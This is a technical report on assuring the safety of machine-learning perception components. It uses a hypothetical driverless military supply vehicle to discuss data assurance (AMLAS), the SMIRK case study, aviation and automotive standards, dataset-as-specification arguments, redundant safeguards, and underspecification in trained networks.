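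Balance describes how the examples are distributed. Hawkins and colleagues mention a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure that doctors would use for both men and women, but 93.6 percent of its training data came from men. The Army's measure of class balance would not detect this imbalance because it compares only the number of examples with each label.

The team must also keep three records. A justification report explains why data that met the data requirements would be good enough to train a model that meets its safety requirements. A generation log records where the data came from, how the team processed it and which data the team simulated. The validation results compare the finished datasets with the data requirements, and the team must justify every shortfall.

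Training data will have gaps. Hawkins and colleagues describe a detector for 43 kinds of road sign across seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction. That makes 16,856 combinations, and a check might find no picture of a half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain early in the morning. They accept that most practical datasets can't be complete, and ask developers to identify the gaps and explain why they are tolerable. But neither AMLAS nor data hazard analysis determines how many pictures of each combination are enough. AMLAS leaves that to expert review and statistics.

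### Data that developers never see

AMLAS divides data into development, internal test and verification data, instead of the usual training, validation and test sets. Development data includes the training and validation sets. Developers use the internal test data to check their own work, but they must not see the verification data.

People who collect test data, unlike those who collect training data, look for realistic conditions that could make the model fail, especially combinations that ordinary collection would rarely include, such as a soldier lying half under a tarpaulin in the rain. Keeping the test data secret matters because a developer who knows about a failure can add that one picture to the training data. The model would then pass the test but might still miss the next soldier under a tarpaulin.

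This improves on Nagy's random test data because a separate team that studies the hazards might find conditions the developers forgot.

### Where the argument breaks with only data evidence

Suppose the developer of the supply vehicle completes stage 3 perfectly and does nothing else. The labels are correct, every condition appears often enough in the data, and all three records are in order.

Data requirements come from the model's safety requirements, so a mistake in the safety requirements carries over to the data. If a team collected pictures at distances of up to 40 meters but a loaded vehicle needs 60 meters to stop, the dataset could satisfy every data requirement and still be inadequate.

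Evidence about the data also misses later mistakes that leave the dataset unchanged. Developers could choose a network that is too small, or train it until it fits the training pictures closely but does badly on new ones. They could set the score threshold at 0.9 when many people at dusk score only 0.6. Stage 4 calls for reasons and test results to support such choices, and stage 5 calls for independent evidence that the chosen model finds people in new pictures.

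Other problems can arise in the finished vehicle, where the computer may be too slow for the network or a mechanic may mount the camera at a different angle. In stage 6 the developer must also plan for wrong outputs and for conditions outside the original assumptions. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that monitors the light and returns control to the driver when it gets too dark. The supply vehicle has nobody to take over in driverless mode, so it would have to stop.

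In the York argument, verification results are the direct evidence that the model meets its requirements, and the data records give an assessor reasons to trust those results. Carter and colleagues give data a larger role but also require learning assurance, so the two positions are closer than they may seem. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) still call for all six stages in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, even though they regard data as an encoding of the component's specification, much as Carter and colleagues regard examples as low-level requirements.

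AMLAS mainly covers models that learn from labeled examples and stop learning before use. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts it to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Data evidence is harder to separate from model evidence in reinforcement learning, because developers write the reward function in the model stage, but it affects which situations the program explores and therefore what data it learns from.

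### SMIRK, a complete safety case

The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* lists published applications to satellite wildfire detection, sepsis treatment and emergency braking for pedestrians. The braking system, SMIRK, is the closest to the supply vehicle. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues published its code, data and full safety case in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022). They built it for a driving simulator and warn against ever using it in a real vehicle.

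SMIRK uses radar to detect objects on a collision course. When one is less than four seconds away, a neural network with about 7.5 million parameters checks the camera picture for a pedestrian. If it finds one, an out-of-distribution monitor checks whether that part of the picture resembles the training data. The monitor is a second network that compresses the picture, rebuilds it and measures the difference. A large difference suggests that the picture is unlike those used in training, so SMIRK rejects the detection and does not brake.

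Needless emergency braking can also kill. Borg and colleagues reasoned that a driver can still brake for a pedestrian whom SMIRK misses, but can do nothing about a sudden stop.

The operational design domain is deliberately very small. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a rural single-lane road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line. The pedestrian must be upright, so the kneeling soldier in the supply vehicle case would be out of scope.

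Even so, the team wrote 20 data requirements and linked them to the safety requirements in a table. The pictures had to include people 10 to 100 meters away, for example, and speeds from standing still to 15 km/h. Scripts then ran 616 scenes for each of eight human figures and 20 scenes for each of five simple shapes. The result was about 185 GB of data, which the team divided by figure:

| Dataset | People | Shapes |
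|---|---|---|
| Development | Casual man, business-casual woman, businessman | Cylinder |
| Internal test | Casual woman, business-casual man | Sphere, cone |
| Verification | Businesswoman, child, male construction worker | Cube, pyramid |

The internal test data has 139,526 pictures and the verification data has 208,884. Engineers from a company that had no part in training the model led the verification. These are three of their main results:

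| Measure | Requirement | Detector alone | With monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |

The detector alone produced too many false positives. The monitor solved that problem, cutting false positives within 80 meters from 330 to 23, but it also raised the number of pictures with a missed pedestrian from 210 to 2,972. Some of the false positives were not dangerous, because the count includes real pedestrians whose boxes were too large or too small.

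Of the 2,762 misses that the monitor added, 2,546 were pictures of the construction worker, the only man in the verification data. This is probably because nobody in the development data wore work clothes. Yet the detector had trained on the same three figures, and on its own it missed the worker in only 54 of about 67,600 pictures. The same gap in the data seriously affected the monitor but hardly affected the detector, and the team could not have predicted this by inspecting the dataset. With the monitor on, children account for only 294 of the 2,972 misses within 80 meters, although Borg and colleagues single them out as the most difficult group.

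A stricter review of the data might still have revealed a problem. One requirement was that the data include every type of pedestrian in the operating domain. The dataset as a whole met it, but the development data contained no child and no construction worker. Borg and colleagues deliberately kept these figures out of the development data because the simulated images had so little variety. This made the verification more demanding, but under AMLAS, each dataset, including the one used for training, should meet the data requirements.

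The team also tested the whole braking system. The variables they chose allowed 2,430 combinations for scenes with pedestrians, which they reduced to 25 tests that together included every pair of values. SMIRK braked in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the two collisions, it had slowed from 11 to about 3 meters per second. In the other, the pedestrian ran toward the car from 20 meters away, and the car hit them at almost its full speed of 16 meters per second. SMIRK stopped in time in all four tests with the construction worker, and it never braked for a simple shape.

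These results are good evidence of how SMIRK performs in its simulator, but weak evidence of how it would perform on real roads. The simulated scenes contain only what a script puts there, so the detector had few chances to confuse a person with a signpost or a bush. Borg and colleagues consider this lack of varied negative examples a major limitation. All pedestrians had the same radar signature, and the simple shapes all shared a different one. The project also removed most records of which partner had contributed what, because companies feared liability, and a military program could hardly accept that omission in a safety record.

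### How civil rules divide the work

Civil aviation has been working on the same problem for years. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) set out what a standard for machine learning would need. SAE and EUROCAE, a European standards body for aviation equipment, have since drafted one together, called ARP6983 in the US and ED-324 in Europe.

SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes a process centered on learning assurance. Requirements at the system level govern both the quality of the data and the performance of the model. The draft keeps much of the conventional approach:

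| Conventional practice | Under the draft |
|---|---|
| Assess the hazards of each function | Kept; the severity determines which objectives apply |
| Use existing standards for systems and ordinary software | Kept |
| Set requirements and verify performance | Changed; requirements also cover data, and safety depends on performance thresholds and acceptable error |
| Trace low-level design to functional requirements | Not directly possible for the model; learning assurance addresses the gap |

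The draft also excludes the most safety-critical functions, which matter most here. Aviation grades software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where it has no safety effect. The first issue of ARP6983 goes no higher than level C. It allows only supervised learning that ends before use, and leaves out information security and human factors. Ordinary aviation software at level C needs statement coverage but not MC/DC, so it requires less code evidence than software at level A. The supply vehicle's detector would fall outside the draft's scope because its failure could be catastrophic, even if the developer had excellent evidence about both the data and the model.

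The first SAE ballot drew about 1,800 comments. In August 2025 the committee planned a second ballot for March 2026 and publication in June, while EUROCAE's WG-114 working group page listed a draft with a target date of December 31, 2026. A developer who relies on the text should name the version, because details such as the number of objectives may change between drafts.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) includes learning assurance among the new concepts in its guidance on machine learning. It uses the term more broadly than Carter and colleagues do, to cover data management as well as training and testing the model. A developer following EASA's guidance would therefore treat data assurance as part of learning assurance. The ordinary code around the model remains subject to the usual software standards.

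EASA began turning these ideas into rules with a formal proposal on AI trustworthiness, which the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025) dates to November 10, 2025. The proposal responds to the EU's AI Act and aims to maintain the current level of safety. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), it covers systems that assist people and systems that work with them, and includes human factors and ethics as well as AI assurance. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. Such proposals are not binding until the authorities adopt them.

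Carmakers already have published guidance on artificial intelligence and safety in ISO/PAS 8800, which came out in December 2024 as a publicly available specification, a step below a full international standard. It works alongside two older standards. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions and still applies to conventional software such as a braking rule. ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as when a camera system works as designed but fails to recognize a pedestrian. ISO/PAS 8800 adds guidance on data, models and the safety argument that connects them, so it too treats data as only part of the evidence.

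### How much confidence the documents add

AMLAS calls for 34 documents and other items, and Borg and colleagues found that even SMIRK's tiny operating domain led to a large safety case. Critics can fairly ask how much each item adds, since a large safety case may impress a review board without making the conclusion much more certain.

Suppose the supply vehicle's argument needs six claims, one for each stage, and assessors are 95 percent confident in each. If the doubts never overlap, they add up, and confidence that all six claims are true falls to 1 − 6 × 0.05 = 0.70. If all six claims depend on the same doubtful assumption, confidence could stay at 0.95. Overall confidence could be anywhere between these two figures, and the 95 percent would itself be a guess.

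Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) address this problem in templates for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. They ask safety engineers to write down "defeaters," which are reasons why a claim might not hold. Some suggest that the claim is false, such as a trial in which the vehicle hit a dummy. Others weaken the support for it, such as the fact that every test picture came from one base. The engineers then add evidence or change the argument until they judge that the doubt no longer matters. This gives reviewers something specific to challenge, but Bloomfield and colleagues still consider how to calculate overall confidence a research topic.

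SMIRK shows how an error can survive in a careful safety case. One requirement is that the system miss a pedestrian no more than once in a sequence of five pictures, for 99 percent of sequences. This allows 1 percent of sequences to be worse, but the table of test results allows 3 percent. With the monitor on, the verification result was 2.3 percent, which meets the table's limit but not the written requirement. Borg and colleagues concluded that SMIRK met all its requirements, although the project had included formal inspections of the requirements and independent verification.

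One defense of safety cases is that they record both the requirement and the result, so an outsider can find this mismatch. In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) argue that some uncertainty will always remain for complex systems in complex surroundings, and they recommend repeated review and openness about how strong each safety claim is. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that safety cases create false certainty, but a program manager still can't learn from it how likely the supply vehicle is to hit someone.

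Even for conventional code, nobody can calculate how much full MC/DC coverage reduces the probability of an accident. Engineers accept such evidence partly because they have decades of experience with software built that way. They have far less experience with learned components in service, so a reviewer has little basis for judging whether a completed AMLAS case deserves the same trust.

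## The case against treating a dataset as a specification

Carter and colleagues regard training examples as low-level requirements, and the York engineers regard data as an encoding of what a component should do. Engineers at the University of Waterloo argue that a dataset can't serve as a specification. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) makes the argument for the road-vehicle standard, and *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) develops it at greater length. The argument applies just as well to MIL-STD-882E, because engineers who follow that standard also check software against written requirements.

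### Finite examples and unlimited cases

The argument has four premises:

1. To show that software controls a hazard, engineers compare it with a specification that covers every input it could receive.
2. A training set gives the right answer for a finite number of inputs, and nothing guarantees that they represent the rest.
3. Training pushes a model to agree with its training set, so that agreement is no independent check on the model.
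4. For concepts such as "pedestrian," nobody can write a complete specification to fill the gap.

If all four hold, a model can satisfy its training set without anyone having shown that the hazard is under control.

The difference is easy to see in symbols. Let *F* be the function that turns a picture *I* into an output. Salay and Czarnecki write a specification as a pair of conditions:

for every *I*: if *I* satisfies *pre*, then (*I*, *F*(*I*)) satisfies *post*

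A training set of *N* examples contains only a list:

*F*(*I*₁) = *O*₁, *F*(*I*₂) = *O*₂, …, *F*(*I*ₙ) = *O*ₙ

A program could store every training picture with its label and report "no person" for any other picture. It would match the entire training set, but a car that relied on it would not brake for pedestrians. A real detector does far better on new pictures, but an engineer can't learn that from the training set, because both programs fit it.

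Testing on a finite dataset still provides some evidence. If engineers test the detector on 3,000 random pictures of people from real operation and it finds everyone, they can be 95 percent confident that it misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 people in operation. But that rate is an average, and the 3,000 pictures may include nobody lying under a tarpaulin. Salay and colleagues point out that error estimates carry only a statistical guarantee, and that dangerous cases are often rare even in a representative dataset.

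The premise about complete specifications is the easiest to attack, because ordinary software rarely has them either. The military's software safety guide attributes most defects to missing or ambiguous requirements. However, an engineer can read the braking rule and work out what it will do in a case the requirements left out. Nobody can do that with a detector's weights, so a gap in the detector's specification is more dangerous.

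Salay and Czarnecki tried to measure that damage. They took the verification and testing methods that ISO 26262 recommends, counted the highly recommended ones double, and calculated what share would still apply in two situations:

| Situation | Verification methods | Testing methods |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the implementation | 50% | 52% |
| A specification, but nobody can interpret the implementation | 26% | 97% |

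The person detector has both problems. These figures are only a rough guide because they count methods, not the faults each method would find. Still, they show that a better specification alone would make testing usable but leave most verification methods unusable.

### Why nobody can define a pedestrian

Salay and Czarnecki give conditions that partly define a pedestrian. Their sufficient condition is an object with a head, a torso, two arms and two legs, properly connected and standing up. Anything that meets it is definitely a pedestrian, but it misses somebody in a wheelchair or a soldier whose head is behind a crate. A necessary condition, such as being less than 8 feet tall, rules out anything that fails it, but most bushes and fence posts meet it too.

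Salay and Czarnecki concede that even the sufficient condition holds only with high likelihood. A test-track dummy satisfies it perfectly without being a pedestrian. The condition also defines "pedestrian" using "leg," "arm" and "torso," which nobody can completely define in terms of brightness values either. Salay and Czarnecki call this the grounding problem.

Salay and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that people need examples as well as rules to form such categories. This weakens the harshest reading of their argument, that developers who rely on examples have neglected to write a better specification, because they haven't if no complete rule exists. Salay and colleagues think that perception may require machine learning, and that ISO 26262 should drop its demand for a complete specification in such cases. But they reject the idea that the training set alone can then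 take the specification's place.

### Data requirements as the specification

Supporters of data assurance can reply that the data requirements are the specification, and the pictures merely satisfy them. Salay and Czarnecki themselves want data requirements, and would rewrite the ISO 26262 rule on software safety requirements so that each learned component needs two documents: the strongest partial specification of its behavior that anyone can write, and a specification of its dataset. The dataset should cover the range of inputs, with more examples where a mistake would be more dangerous. Since completeness is unattainable, Salay and colleagues accept coverage instead, as software testers do when they choose test cases.

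This reply is half right for the supply vehicle. The requirement for 3,000 training pictures of kneeling, sitting or lying people at dusk is general, and an auditor can check it. But it applies only to the dataset, which would still meet it if a programmer replaced the detector's weights with random numbers. A specification of the braking rule, by contrast, would at least expose a broken braking rule.

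The argument lacks a necessary step, the claim that training on such a dataset produces a detector that finds such people. Nothing in the data requirements supports this claim, and experiments on models that fit the same data equally well give reason to doubt it.

### Test data as requirements and training data as design

In *Engineering problems in machine learning systems*, Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019), who work for the car-parts maker DENSO, try to supply that link by giving test data and training data different roles. The specification of the test data serves as the model's requirements. The training data is "a large indirect part of the design specification," and engineers adjust it until the model performs well enough on the test data.

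The developer describes the environment before collecting any data. In the example, 40 percent of driving is on fine days, 30 percent on fine nights, 20 percent on rainy days and 10 percent on rainy nights, and the test data must follow those proportions. Performance targets also vary by condition. The model should recognize 90 percent of pedestrians by day and 85 percent at night, with separate targets for vehicles. These numbers only illustrate the method, since no safety board would allow an unattended vehicle to miss one person in ten.

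This improves on data requirements alone, because a detector with random weights would fail the performance targets. It also gives developers a reason not to split one collection of pictures into training and test sets. Under Kuwajima and colleagues' scheme, the training data can contain far more kneeling soldiers than the vehicle will ever meet, while the test data matches real operating conditions.

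A detector can meet its target for a whole condition, such as daytime, and still have a deadly failure. If 2 percent of the people in the daytime test pictures are lying down, a detector could miss all of them, find 92 percent of the others and still reach 90 percent overall. The developer can add a separate target for people lying down, but only after thinking of it. Realistic test data will also contain few rare cases, so the developer needs additional test sets for those.

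Kuwajima and colleagues consider the lack of a direct design specification unavoidable, and in 2019 they knew of no widely accepted process for designing training data. They propose that developers record the model's structure, the training settings and even the random number seeds, so that others could repeat the training. These records could help with the design analysis in MIL-STD-882E, because an analyst who can't read a design in the weights could at least examine the data and settings that produced them. The evidence is still indirect, because it doesn't let an engineer predict what the software will do, as a conventional design does.

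### Partial specifications of behavior

A developer who can't fully specify a detector's behavior can still write what Salay and Czarnecki call a partial specification, a formal constraint that every pair of input and output must satisfy. Developers can use one to generate training images, choose a type of network, guide training, check the finished model and monitor its outputs in use.

Some constraints describe how the output should respond to a change in the input. If *g* changes the picture and *g*′ changes the output, the rule is:

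for every *I*: *F*(*g*(*I*)) = *g*′(*F*(*I*))

For the person detector, *g* could mirror the picture and *g*′ could move each box to the mirrored position. If the detector finds a soldier on the left of a picture, it should find the same soldier on the right of the mirrored picture. Engineers can run this test without labeling anything, so they can run it on every picture the vehicle has taken.

A detector that never reports a person passes the mirror test every time, because the test measures consistency rather than accuracy. A constraint can therefore be true of all pictures and still permit a disastrous detector. The height limit has a similar weakness. Salay and colleagues suggest using it to discard false alarms, such as a "pedestrian" 12 feet tall, but the supply vehicle's dangerous error is missing a person, and discarding detections can't correct that.

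Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, worked out a more demanding constraint: if a change to a picture doesn't affect people's judgment, it shouldn't affect the model's. To make that checkable, they needed a measure of change that matched human vision. They used an existing score called visual information fidelity (VIF), which is 1 for a picture as good as the original and falls toward 0 as the picture gets worse:

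visual change = 1 − VIF

Changes that people can't see, or that improve the picture, count as zero.

Hu and colleagues then asked about 2,000 people to recognize cars in pictures altered in eight ways, including frost, blur, brightness and contrast. They chose these changes with the help of the CV-HAZOP list, and used the answers to determine how much change people could tolerate. For frost, the requirement is that a model's accuracy must not fall when the visual change is 0.84 or less. Software can then add frost to ordinary pictures up to that limit and test any model automatically. Hu and colleagues tried this on 13 image classifiers and found reliability gaps that other methods had missed. ResNet50, a well-known network, failed on cars under changes that gave people no trouble.

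A requirement like this would be useful for the supply vehicle, whose camera will have to work in frost and low light. But it only compares the model's performance on frosty pictures with its performance on clear ones. A detector that misses 30 percent of people in clear pictures would satisfy it even if it missed 30 percent in frosty ones, so the developer needs a separate target for clear pictures. A program can also add frost to a photograph much more easily than it can make a standing soldier kneel. And human vision is a lenient standard at dusk. The vehicle will still hit the kneeling soldier if he blends into the bushes so well that people miss him too, but the requirement doesn't cover that case.

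The constraint covers an unlimited number of pictures, but the test checks only a finite number of them. To cover the rest, engineers would need a mathematical proof about the network. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) reports that formal verification still has severe problems with scale and specification when engineers apply it directly to large or open-ended networks.

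Contracts between components have the same problem. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) states the general requirement that the output must fulfil the guarantees for every input that fulfils the assumptions. A contract for the supply vehicle might assume that a person is visible within 40 meters and guarantee a bounding box around that person. This only moves the undefined word "person" into the assumptions. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) describes a method that builds the contract from data instead. This perception contract sets bounds on a vision system's outputs, and engineers can then prove that the car stays in its lane if the outputs stay within those bounds. They check only by experiment whether the real vision system stays within them.

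The replies therefore only partly resolve the problem. Data requirements control what goes into training, performance targets catch a bad detector in listed conditions, and partial specifications catch some errors in unlisted ones. A developer should use all three, but none of them establishes that the detector will find the next soldier on the track. An engineer could work that out from a specification and a readable program together.

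### Giving the detector less to do

Salay and colleagues doubt that more or better training data could ever bring the error rate low enough for the highest integrity levels, because the number of combinations of conditions grows too fast. They would therefore require fault tolerance, meaning a design that stays safe when the learned component is wrong.

Salay and Czarnecki recommend that developers first ask whether the safety requirement needs machine learning at all. Nobody can completely specify "detect all pedestrians within 10 meters," but engineers can specify "detect obstacles within 10 meters" in terms of size and distance, and meet that requirement with lidar or radar and ordinary code. Every pedestrian is an obstacle, so a vehicle that stops for all obstacles stops for pedestrians. This substitution fails if a vehicle must choose which of two obstacles to hit, but the supply vehicle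 can stop instead.

Salay and Czarnecki call this arrangement a safety envelope. The programmed part guarantees safety, and the learned part improves behavior within the limits. The person detector could still slow the vehicle smoothly when it detects somebody walking toward the track. In a related design called Simplex, a simple and verifiable component takes over when the learned one has low confidence. Zheng and colleagues build their 2026 proposal around this design, with a runtime monitor that hands control to a verified safe controller. They argue that because engineers can't completely specify or analyze the learned part, engineers should assure the whole system.

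Nagy and Sivapragasam reach the same conclusion from the military standard. Until new methods of analysis exist, they consider reducing the software's control over the hazard the most effective remedy. They aim for category 3, the safest category available to software that commands dangerous hardware or supplies safety-critical information. A human or conventional technology could provide the necessary check.

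A human check looks cheap, but the arithmetic is against it. A vehicle's stopping distance is:

*d* = *vt* + *v*² ÷ 2*a*

Here *v* is the speed, *t* the delay before the brakes take effect and *a* the deceleration. At 10 meters per second, with a delay of one second and a deceleration of 2 meters per second squared, the supply vehicle needs 35 meters to stop. If a remote operator first sees a soldier at 40 meters, the operator has half a second to decide. At 3 meters per second the operator would have more than 11 seconds, so the human check works only for a very slow vehicle.

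An obstacle sensor can react in time. The developer could add a lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and write ordinary code that brakes for anything at least 20 centimeters high in the vehicle's path within 35 meters. But one sensor probably isn't enough, because MIL-STD-882E requires several independent safeguards for category 3. A single backup fits category 2, which leaves the index at 1.

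The developer could therefore add a radar as well, with its own power supply, and a separate safety controller that releases the brakes only under this rule:

drive = *C* and *L* and *R*

*C* means that the camera's detector reports no person, *L* means that the lidar reports a clear path, and *R* means that the radar reports a clear path. A missing signal counts as false. The detector can no longer keep the vehicle moving on its own, because either the lidar or the radar can stop the vehicle.

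| Design | Likely category | Index | Code analysis of the detector | Risk if tasks are incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 1 | 1 | Required | High |
| Detector and lidar | 2 | 1 | Required | High |
| Detector, lidar, radar and safety controller | 3 | 2 | Not required | Serious |

The last design removes the task that nobody could perform. The sensors and controller add work, because the standard also counts anything a program adds to mitigate a catastrophic hazard as a safety-critical item. But their rules are short and explicit, and engineers know how to trace, review and test them. The design also fits the standard's order of preference for reducing risk, which ranks engineered safety features first, then warnings, then procedures and training. A sign telling soldiers to keep off the track would come last, and the standard advises against relying on such measures alone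 when a hazard could kill.

### Where the safeguard fails too

The case for redundancy depends on the safeguards failing at different times from the detector. If the detector misses 1 person in 100, the other sensors together miss 1 in 1,000, and the failures are independent, all of them miss the same person once in 100,000 encounters. But if thick dust makes them all fail at once, and dust accounts for 1 encounter in 2,000, the vehicle hits somebody about 50 times as often as it would if the failures were independent. NASA notes in its software engineering handbook that backup equipment of a different design doesn't help if all the power runs through one conduit and something cuts it.

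Ordinary decisions can also create blind spots. Grass beside a military track easily grows above the sensors' 20-centimeter limit, and a vehicle that stops for grass is useless. If the developer raises the limit to 50 centimeters, the sensors ignore a soldier lying on the track, the person the detector is most likely to miss. If the developer leaves the limit alone, somebody in the field may switch off the sensors to get the supplies through, which returns the vehicle to category 1 without any documentation. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) treats a learned model as inherently unreliable and puts safeguards around it, but it also examines what happens if each safeguard's action is absent, wrong, badly timed, out of sequence, too long or too short. A program that claims category 3 ought to do the same for every sensor.

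Learned safeguards need even more suspicion. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a monitor that uses labeled pictures, with notes on conditions such as weather, to learn when a vision system is unreliable. Training the monitor on different data from the vision system helps, but neither will have learned about dusk if it is missing from both datasets. Salay and colleagues' idea of comparing two recognizers with different training sets calls for the same caution. If both sets contain only pictures taken at noon, the recognizers can agree with each other and both be wrong at dusk.

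A safeguard that works on the detector's output has a different weakness. *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures* (Cheng, Schuster and Burton, 2021) describes a conservative processing step added after a pedestrian detector to deal with badly placed boxes, and turns the argument for it into formal proof obligations. Theorem proving was useful here because it revealed that the argument lacked some necessary claims. But the processing step needs a box to work on, so it can't help when the detector misses a pedestrian entirely.

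The response to an alarm also matters. Borg and colleagues designed SMIRK so that unfamiliar input cancels the braking, which is why the system lost so many correct detections of the construction worker. The supply vehicle should instead stop when it receives unfamiliar input, so that the same mistake would cause a delay of a few minutes rather than a death.

Changing the category also leaves the detector unchanged, so it has the same weights and misses the same people. The design analysis and test coverage that remain at index 2 provide no more evidence about it than before. The lower index is legitimate, because the index is supposed to reflect how much control the software has, and the detector does have less. But a review board shouldn't take the lower index as evidence that the detector works.

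Many learned functions have no simpler substitute. Nagy and Sivapragasam observe that an AI system is often the only one that reviews the data and acts on it. Their delivery robots must hand a hazardous package to one particular person. Detecting obstacles can substitute for detecting people, but no easily measured property identifies the right person. Lidar, for example, can't tell the recipient from a stranger of the same height.

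For these functions, Nagy and Sivapragasam ask the developer to document why no human or conventional check is possible and to give the function's expected success rate and known weaknesses. The developer must also state where the training data came from and whether it is real or synthetic, justify the sources, explain whether there is enough data, and say whether outsiders will review it and confirm the success rate. Most of these items concern data. A program that can't build an interlock has to rely much more on data evidence, which would otherwise be one protection among several, and the function keeps its index of 1.

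## Whether training data determines how a model behaves

A safety argument can rest on a dataset only if the dataset largely determines what the trained model does. Code determines behavior in this way, since building the same braking code twice produces the same behavior. A fault that a reviewer has ruled out in the code is therefore also ruled out on the vehicle. For data to replace code in the argument, two detectors trained on the same images should miss the same people, or at least miss people equally often in the conditions that matter for safety.

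### Many models can fit the same pictures

Suppose a very simple detector computes its score from two features of a picture:

score = *a* × *S* + *b* × *H*

Suppose a detector gives each picture the score *aS* + *bH*, where *S* is 1 if the picture contains the outline of a head and shoulders, *H* is 1 if it contains a helmet, and each is 0 otherwise. Every person in the training data wears a helmet, and the empty scenes contain neither feature. The correct score is 1 for a person and 0 for an empty scene, so any weights with *a* + *b* = 1 fit the data exactly. One training run might end with *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.1, and another with *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.8. Both detectors score every new picture from the same collection correctly, but the first gives a bareheaded mechanic 0.9 and the second gives 0.2.

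D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this problem underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data but behave differently elsewhere. Underspecification is separate from Salay and Czarnecki's objection that nobody can write down everything a detector should do, and it can remain even when test scores are excellent.

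To measure it, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. The copies differed only in their random seed, the number that sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network that had already learned from a much bigger collection. They then tested all the copies on ordinary pictures, on badly corrupted ones, and on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings:

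| Test pictures | ResNet-50: mean accuracy (standard deviation) | BiT: mean accuracy (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 copies varied about 24 times as much on pixelated pictures as on ordinary ones, and a copy's score on ordinary pictures did little to predict its score on corrupted ones. The larger network was more accurate throughout, but its copies still diverged. The 56-point drop in accuracy on pixelated pictures is a far bigger problem than the 2.4-point spread between copies. For altered brightness, the spread was small enough that most developers would ignore it.

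A medical experiment by the same team is closer to the supply vehicle's situation because it involved a change of camera. The team fine-tuned ten copies of a network that diagnoses diabetic eye disease, then tested them on pictures from a type of camera missing from the training data. The copies varied more on these pictures than on the standard test set. There were only 287 pictures from the new camera, compared with 3,712 in the standard set, but a statistical test indicated that the small sample did not explain the difference. A maintenance depot that fits a different camera to the vehicle could run into the same problem.

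### Shortcuts, which better data can fix

Sometimes the data favors the wrong rule, and then every copy trained on it is likely to learn that rule. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) argues that many failures of deep learning are symptoms of this problem. A shortcut is a rule that works on the usual test data but fails in harder or different conditions. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin cancer network that relied heavily on surgical ink, because doctors had drawn around the lesions they found suspicious.

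The supply vehicle's developer could create a shortcut by photographing soldiers at dusk only during physical training, when they all wear reflective belts. A bright belt is easier to detect than a dim outline, so the detector learns to rely on belts. It does well on test pictures from the same evenings but misses soldiers without belts.

Shortcuts are a good argument for data assurance, because an engineer can find this one by counting the belts. Better data can also resolve an ambiguity that the seed would otherwise resolve. In the two-feature detector, a single picture of a bareheaded person forces *a* to be 1 and therefore *b* to be 0, but someone has to think of including bareheaded people. D'Amour and colleagues found that models trained identically except for the seed can learn different shortcuts, so fixing the one found in a prototype does not guarantee that the next version has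 no others.

### How much of the variation is real

In *Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems* (2020), Pham, Qian and colleagues trained several image classifiers 16 times each with identical settings. The accuracy of one small network, LeNet5, ranged from 8.6 to 99.0 percent. Four of those runs had failed, which any developer would notice. Excluding failed runs, the largest accuracy gap between runs of the same network was 10.8 percentage points.

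Even with every random seed fixed and the same software and graphics processor, accuracy on a task with 100 classes ranged from 77.3 to 80.2 percent. For the class "camel," it ranged from 38.1 to 90.5 percent. If the class had been "person lying down," the overall accuracy would have barely reflected the problem.

In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, Jordan (2023) gave the most important reply, that much of this variation is luck with a particular set of test pictures. Jordan trained 60,000 copies of a classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. The best and worst copies differed by 1.4 percentage points of accuracy on the 10,000 test pictures. When Jordan split those pictures in half, the copies in the top quarter on one half did only 0.02 points better than average on the other. Jordan estimated that the copies' accuracy would have a standard deviation of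 just 0.033 points on an endless supply of similar pictures. For 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet, the estimate was 0.034.

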